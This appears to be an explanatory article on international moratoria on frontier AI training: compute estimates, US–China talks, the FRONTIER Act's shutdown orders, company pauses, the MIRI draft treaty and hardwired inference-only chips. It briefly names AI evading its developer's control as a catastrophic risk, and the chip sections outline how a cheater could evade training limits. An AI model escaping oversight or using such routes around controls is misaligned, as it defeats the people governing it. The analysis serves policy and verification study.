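# International moratoria on AI development: technology restrictions, verification and lead time

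## What an AI moratorium would stop, and where governments stand

An international moratorium on AI development would be an agreement among governments to ban a specified kind of AI work, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met, and to enforce the ban on everyone within their borders. No such moratorium exists. Supporters fear that developers will build superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. Their proposals mostly cover frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and would not restrict ordinary software.

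A typical recent treaty proposal appears in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. He considered penalties ranging from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure. He granted that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work, and that some verification methods might not be feasible.

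### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer's program has the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing software and the program strengthens whatever tendencies led to success.

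Developers improve models by using more computing power, better algorithms (the design of the model and the method for training it), and more or better data. Each can partly substitute for the others, so if a government limited only computing power, developers could still look for algorithms that achieve more with the same chips. Treaty designers nonetheless concentrate on computing power because chips, which sit in buildings and draw electricity, are easier to monitor than an algorithm that fits in a file or a researcher's head.

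Engineers count the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is a quantity of arithmetic and not a speed. For the usual kind of language model a rough formula gives that total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

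For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a developer might get 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take one chip about 475 years, or 10,000 chips about 17 days. These are round numbers for illustration, and the largest actual runs are much bigger.

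Inference is the computation that runs a finished model, for example when it answers a user's question. It doesn't adjust the model's parameters, so it takes only about 2 × N operations per token. The model in the example could write a 1,000-token answer with about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, one thirty-billionth of what its training took. A ban on training alone would not switch off the systems people already use, because developers could keep running and copying every model they had finished. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, which makes inspection harder. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further, because the model produces enormous numbers of trial answers during training, and producing them is inference.

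### What separates a moratorium from other measures

A moratorium is imposed by governments and is binding. In a company pause, a developer stops some of its own work, as several did in 2026, and can start again whenever it likes. A slowdown lowers the pace of development without stopping it, for instance by capping how much training runs may grow each year.

Safety rules let development continue under conditions such as tests before release or an outside audit. But a law that forbids training until the developer proves the model will be safe amounts to a moratorium for as long as nobody can prove this. A ban on one use restricts less than a moratorium because development of the technology can continue. For example, two states could forbid AI from launching weapons without human authorization while both kept training stronger models.

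Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping its word, is easier for some kinds of moratorium than for others. Inspectors checking a ban on large training runs can start with chips, buildings and power lines. To check a ban on a military use, they would need to know how another country's commanders make decisions, which few armed forces would let them observe.

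### The early argument about arms control

By 2009, some writers had called for regulation to slow AI development and allow more time to make intelligent machines safe. Others had replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, and some of them pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation efforts. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined where that comparison does not hold. It focused on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors so quickly that humans have no time to deliberate or supervise.

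Shulman and Armstrong set out the comparison more fully in a 2011 extended abstract. They reasoned that a new nuclear power is a tolerable threat to its neighbours because deterrence has been stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. AI capable of an intelligence explosion would endanger every state just by existing, either through an accident or by giving its owner military dominance. They concluded that states would therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons.

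The potential gains from AI also give governments a reason to race. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with spies inside the American project. Shulman and Armstrong argued that if AI sped up research enough, a lead of a few months could put a rival many generations of technology behind. The winner would keep most of the benefit, while everyone would bear the risk of a fatal accident, so each competitor would have a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. They added that the powers least concerned about the risk would be the most likely to lead.

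They saw politics and verification as the main obstacles to an agreement. AI brings large everyday benefits, so they thought an outright ban would seem to need strong evidence of very high near-term risks. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but they thought AI research could proceed with only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every participating state. Punishment would also be difficult, because a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand sanctions.

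The early claim was that governments would have an unusually strong motive to cooperate if they came to believe in the danger, and that the difficulty would then be checking one another's compliance. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, presents this view alongside opposing ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.) In the survey, Shulman suggests that the destabilising effect of AGI could make world leaders cooperate more than usual, while Gubrud argues that automation would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. Miller, also cited there, feared that a state losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike. He also thought that most states would break a treaty because they could so easily run a secret programme.

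Several of the proposals in the survey come close to what people now call a moratorium. Wilson, whose scheme was possibly the most detailed, wanted a treaty under which a body of experts would judge whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate it or even prohibit it for a time. Shulman had suggested using machines as inspectors. A state could give them unlimited access to its secrets if they could communicate nothing except violations of the treaty. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could write the rule, because no clear line divides AGI from narrower AI. Later arguments about lead time depend on their other worry, that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everybody. AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

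Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, chiefly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they could not say which kind of regulation would work best. They rejected relinquishment, the abandonment of the technology, as not viable because nobody had ever successfully given up a general, multi-use technology for good. That is a fair objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a temporary ban, though they also classed as relinquishment a proposal to outlaw AGI only until solutions were available.

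Developers of frontier models now need far more than skilled people and some computers, which the early debate assumed would be enough. The 10,000 chips in the example above suggest the scale. Sotala and Yampolskiy partly anticipated this change. They noted that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect, and they cited Branwen's observation that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive factories that regulators could easily find. Defining what a moratorium covers is still a problem. A limit in FLOP is easy to write down, but it measures the computation that went into a model and is only an indirect measure of the model's danger.

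### Where governments stand in December 2026

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation was unlikely in the near future, and when they wrote, mainstream academics did not see AGI as a serious threat. Heads of state now discuss AI risk with each other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to a bilateral dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", the term in the dialogue's name, for AI in general, not for systems that surpass humans.

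The dialogue has modest aims. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part in the decision, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This is a loose ban on one use of AI. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump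 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Trump went a little further on 20 November and promised "joint guardrails" with Xi, though he had previously insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no content or date. In Shenzhen the same week, he had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted by VOA. Neither leader has announced a limit on training. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms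 rent in data centres abroad. Such controls may slow Chinese training but do not restrict American developers, whereas a moratorium would stop training in both countries.

The US administration relies on a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the six companies agreed on at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January. These commitments allow training to continue. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development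 and a ban on superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027.

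## How a government can halt private AI development

Private companies train most frontier models. A treaty banning large training runs would oblige the United States to stop companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from conducting them, but it might not make the runs illegal, because many treaties bind private parties in American law only after Congress passes an implementing statute. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. A similar delay under an AI moratorium could let companies continue large training runs for a year and a half after their government had promised to stop them.

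A government would need legal powers in place before a moratorium began to comply with it from the first day. Existing laws and recent bills offer several such powers, but legislators designed most of them to make development safer or to protect secrets, and few could halt a whole industry.

### Licensing and outright bans

Under a licensing law, a developer would need a regulator's permission before starting a training run above a set size. The regulator could halt the industry by refusing every application, without proving that a particular model was dangerous. Such a law would take time to set up because an agency would have to hire people able to judge the applications. It would fail if developers could train dangerous models with runs below the limit.

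The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, would license the outside organisations that assess developers, but not the training runs themselves. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on companies that in the previous three years earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds by regulation, but the bill does not mention a power to lower them. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would probably have to amend the law to cover it.

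Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up tests of frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A company could still train a model and use it internally without releasing it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This would write the aim of a moratorium directly into law, but to enforce the ban in time, prosecutors would have to predict a model's abilities before the developer finishes training it.

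### Emergency shutdown orders

The FRONTIER Act would create a power to stop AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan still listed it as pending in September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

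Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

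The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, which would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would normally warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To extend the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed for up to 90 days at a time.

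To limit evasion, the draft would make an order binding on the company's affiliates and successors, and on anyone who knowingly helped it continue the forbidden work. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington would hear challenges to final orders, which would remain in force unless the court suspended them.

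These orders can stop one dangerous model quickly but are poorly suited to stopping an industry. Each order must name a developer and its models, and the developer must already have trained a frontier model or started to. A ten-year halt would require about 40 renewals per company, each with a new finding that the risk would be imminent. Supporters of a moratorium want to stop development well before anyone can show imminent risk.

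A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the department could order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, and that the companies would have to build the technical means to do so. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Requiring shutdown controls is useful because an order to stop achieves little if the company cannot quickly find and switch off every running copy.

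The European Union already has a power of this general kind. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The rule applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, and a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider, which could take time. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could lose its European customers and still train its next model in the United States.

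### Data-centre permits and electricity

Governments can also refuse building permits or grid connections for new data centres. Texas, for example, has paused grid approvals for them. Officials can impose such a pause without evidence about any AI model, and it binds companies waiting to connect a site. It affects AI development only from the date the new site would have opened, and a developer may be able to build in another state or country.

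The larger gap in a construction pause is that companies could keep training models at existing sites. Suppose a company already has 100,000 H100 chips, each working at 40% of its peak rate as in the earlier example. They would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, or twelve such runs in a year. The company could train faster by moving chips from inference to training, or by replacing old chips with more efficient ones that run on the same electricity supply. A construction pause would slow the growth of computing power, but the company could still train stronger models as its algorithms improved.

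A government could instead cut the power to existing data centers. That would stop training immediately, but it would also stop every other service on the same machines, including finished AI models and the ordinary software of other businesses that rent space there, so officials would be reluctant to keep the power off for long.

### Secrecy and export law

Secrecy law restricts what people may disclose. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Commissioner for Patents can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. An AI company can avoid such an order by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Even under an order, a company can generally keep developing the invention in private.

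Export law binds companies that send controlled goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department can change the rules quickly because it doesn't have to hold the usual public comment period. But a company that trains a model at home with its own staff and chips may not be exporting anything. Classifying companies' research also works against a treaty in one respect, because it leaves the government with less to show foreign inspectors.

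### State takeover

Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), doubted that powerful countries would let private AI research continue indefinitely. He expected that the US military would eventually confiscate an AI project from a company like Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He allowed that AI might advance too suddenly for governments to react, or that developers might stay hidden or flee to a country that protected them.

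An American president would need Congress to authorize a takeover of private AI developers. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to do so. Even with a law permitting a takeover, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so taking over even one leading developer would be extremely expensive.

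A takeover would give officials direct control of a company's chips and models. Training would end only if they chose to end it, and a government afraid of a foreign rival might prefer to continue in secret. The FRONTIER Act would not restrain such a project, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### What companies paused in 2026

Developers voluntarily stopped some of their work in 2026 while these bills were pending in Congress. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI set no end date. The Associated Press reported at the time that the company would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards,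 so OpenAI itself would decide when that condition was met.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that they will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

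Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable, but it can use it for safety work. Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and may be able to check some of this.

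Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and that is the case in which Anthropic withdrew it. The November delay is evidence that competition has not ended all voluntary restraint, but Anthropic chose its length and can end it at will. Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

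Companies might restrain themselves for longer if they were sure their rivals would do the same. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. But competitors that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, and the risk is serious enough that lawyers have published advice on it (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). A statute would solve both problems by binding every company and removing the need for a private agreement.

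### Amodei's proposed law and OpenAI's answer

Amodei has come to support legislation, though not a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that progress could outrun developers' ability to control it. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believed that, with current models to study, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training. Some of the coordination this required, he said, would be legally difficult without government support.

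Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law and names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI.

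The speed limit applies to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could control the pace of development by blocking models that passed a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. States could impose stricter rules than the federal government. According to Mynavi News, companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

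A law that sets standards for AI models above a certain capability would amount to a moratorium on the strongest models if the standards were strict enough. Capability is hard to use as a threshold, however, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it begins but learns much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards. To act before training ends, the regulator would have to rely on forecasts or interrupt the run for tests.

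Critics say the waiting periods are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models between the takeoff of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then add at most 84 days. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would add at most 360 to 540 days, which is near the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The actual delays could be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Häggström thinks that developers should stop altogether. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the underlying assumption that careful management can make the risks acceptable, which he says Amodei asserts without really arguing for it.

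A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It argues for continuing to build AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, beginning with people's ability to monitor what the model is doing.

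OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A law would therefore need a standard test. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger, so two models with the same score might present different risks.

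According to UA.News, the statement does not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports that Pachocki has separately called for closer cooperation between governments and developers. OpenAI's leaders were more doubtful about limits in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. The company now says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but it has not proposed a legal way to hold itself or anyone else to that.

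### Objections to a legal halt

Critics suspect that large companies want rules to keep out smaller competitors, a practice known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic in 2025. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies also weakens the charge. But the exemption wouldn't solve the problem if a moratorium froze development and let companies keep selling their finished models, because today's leaders would keep their customers and no newcomer could train a better product.

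In the United States, a developer might also claim that a ban violates its freedom of speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government can reply that a limit on the size of a training run regulates the use of machines, regardless of the ideas the model expresses. This reply is stronger for a limit on computation than for a secrecy order. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act lets courts hear some constitutional challenges to its emergency powers, so a developer could bring a free speech claim before a judge.

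The loss of benefits is a more serious objection. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a halt in training, but cures that depended on stronger models would come later, and some patients would die waiting. Whether the delay is justified depends mainly on how likely the next models are to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Amodei thinks developers can make that risk very small, but advocates of a moratorium disagree.

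He also objects that a halt would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement under which China stopped too, provided that each side could verify the other's compliance.

### Fewer parties to the bargain

Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, for whom coordination might be impossible. Twelve companies form 66 pairs of rivals, compared with one pair for two governments, and any one company can spoil an agreement by continuing to train. If each government can impose a moratorium on its own companies, as the Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests may be possible, an agreement between the two governments replaces one among all twelve companies.

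The argument assumes that governments want to stop the race rather than win it. States can give a project far more money and secrecy than companies can, and Tomasik himself feared that hostility between countries would make them take greater risks with AI. He also noted that private developers might speed up if governments began to take the race seriously. A company that expected a ban in a year would have a reason to finish its next model first, so a government that announced a moratorium long before it could enforce one might make the race worse.

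An agreement between two governments is enough only while every capable developer is under the jurisdiction of one of them. If a company could move its staff and models to a third country with enough chips, that country would have to join the agreement. Tomasik expected other states to act against such havens, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

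## Limits on training runs and on chips

An agreement between the United States and China would have to specify what each government must prevent. Researchers have worked out two detailed designs, but no government has adopted either. A draft treaty from MIRI would ban training runs above a certain size and put almost all AI chips under inspection. A proposal called the hardwired pause would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models and replace those chips with ones that can only run models already trained.

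### The draft treaty's ban on large runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need official approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would not need approval.

By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a developer with 10 trillion tokens of text could train a model of about 17 billion parameters without reaching the ban's threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need six times the permitted amount of compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would also cover new models trained with that much compute. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred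 times the level at which the treaty would ban training.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms and data also let developers train more capable models with the same number of FLOP each year, so a limit that looks strict when diplomats draft it may be loose by the time the treaty takes effect. Governments could change the figures during negotiations or afterwards. People could keep using existing models throughout.

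The ban would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they think someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore be the first members of a council governing the agreement, and would persuade or pressure other states to join.

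### What sixteen chips can do

The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department or a small firm could still own a useful machine.

Suppose that each H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that its owner gets half of that, a little more than the 40% in the earlier examples. Sixteen chips then perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about 15 days, and 10^24 FLOP in 125 million seconds, or about four years. The same calculation for larger clusters gives these times:

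| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 160 | 35 hours | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

The limit on unmonitored chips means that breaking the ban at 10^24 FLOP would take a long time, but it does little to enforce the approval rule. Someone with a legal cluster could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks without telling anyone. A single H100 would reach it in under eight months, so governments would have to control individual chips to make such runs physically difficult. The approval rule therefore depends mostly on owners obeying the law. A breach at that size is less serious, because 99% of the computation needed to reach the ban would still remain.

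Large monitored sites need much closer attention. An operator with 100,000 chips could break the ban within hours, and a monthly inspection might find nothing unusual. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could help distinguish training from inference.

A cheater might not need the full four years. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations a second with eight-bit numbers, which are less precise but sufficient for much of training, so using them would cut the time to about two years. The cheater could also connect several small clusters over the internet. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, worth about $50 million in total, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days if the connections didn't slow them down. In practice the connections would slow them down, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI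 Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. The 16-chip rule would therefore work only if governments also knew who was buying chips in large numbers.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on the hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train AI models, such as those Nvidia makes for today's AI data centres, and make inference-only chips instead. Operators would gradually retire the old chips. The public could keep using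 approved models, but frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years.

Training requires steps that inference does not. To answer a question, a chip reads the model's parameters and passes data forward through them. To train the model, chips must also work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, keeping intermediate results in memory as they do, and then update the parameters. Every chip must also share its results with the others before the next step can begin. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that a model with a trillion parameters has to fit in the combined memory of tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system.

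Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations that training needs. A designer could stop the chip from rewriting parameters, or give it too little memory or too slow a connection to be useful in a large training run. The designer couldn't leave out the arithmetic, because the backward pass consists largely of the same kind of multiplications as the forward pass, which inference also uses.

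Companies already sell chips for inference, but many of them would not restrict training enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that owners could probably repurpose some of them for training easily, and cites a blog post that shows this being done with Amazon's Inferentia chip. Designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training, for instance by having them perform operations only in a fixed order. Even then, people would work hard to get around the restriction.

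The most restrictive version builds a particular model's parameters into the chip's circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes such a chip to save energy during inference. A start-up, Taalas, makes chips for individual models and can adapt its design to a new model in about two months by changing two of roughly 100 metal layers, according to the newsletter article *AI baked into silicon*. The market for such chips has been limited because developers replace their models so often, but a pause on training new models would remove that problem.

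A fixed chip would also preserve the model's faults. If users discovered that an approved model could help someone make a weapon, its developer couldn't retrain the copies already built into chips. The developer would have to rely on filters around the model or ask the owners to replace their chips.

Fithian, Holliday and an economist at Berkeley wrote in Mint that a pause could last "a decade or more". They said this depends on several factors, including how quickly training becomes more efficient, because greater efficiency would let a cheater use fewer old chips. Ten years is thus an estimate for favourable conditions, and it also assumes that the United States and China both want to stop and can each confirm that the other has. Fithian thinks outsiders could greatly slow a superpower that refused to join, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one.

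### Before the old chips are gone

Factories could stop making training-capable chips fairly quickly, but inference-only replacements would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing suitable inference-only chips would take one to four years and rates the task as moderately feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that new AI chips then take even longer to displace old ones. During that period, AI companies could serve more customers only by making better use of the chips they had, and would have a strong reason to lobby for production to resume.

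The old chips could still train frontier models. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Governments would have to register the vast majority of existing chips, which he believes they could do using sales and tax records, and then check that nobody was training models on them. He acknowledges that the tools for those checks are still in development. For its first several years, then, a hardwired pause would need much the same inspections as the MIRI draft.

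Fithian is reassured by the scale of the cheating required. To go well beyond current models, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. He adds that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so it would struggle to cheat on that scale. The same comparison could alarm Chinese officials. If he is right, a single American company could break the pause more easily than their entire country could, and China would rely more heavily on the inspectors until the old chips were gone.

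The hardwired pause has one clear advantage over a ban that lets chip production continue. If factories made only inference-only chips, the stock of chips that a country could use to resume training would shrink each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The supply of computing power grows throughout, even though both sides comply, so a country that secretly resumed training would need less time to reach the old frontier in 2040 than in 2035. If the stock of chips doubled every year, a training run that took 160 days at the start of the pause would take five days at the end. Under the MIRI draft, new chips would go to monitored sites, but a government could expel the inspectors and use the chips for training.

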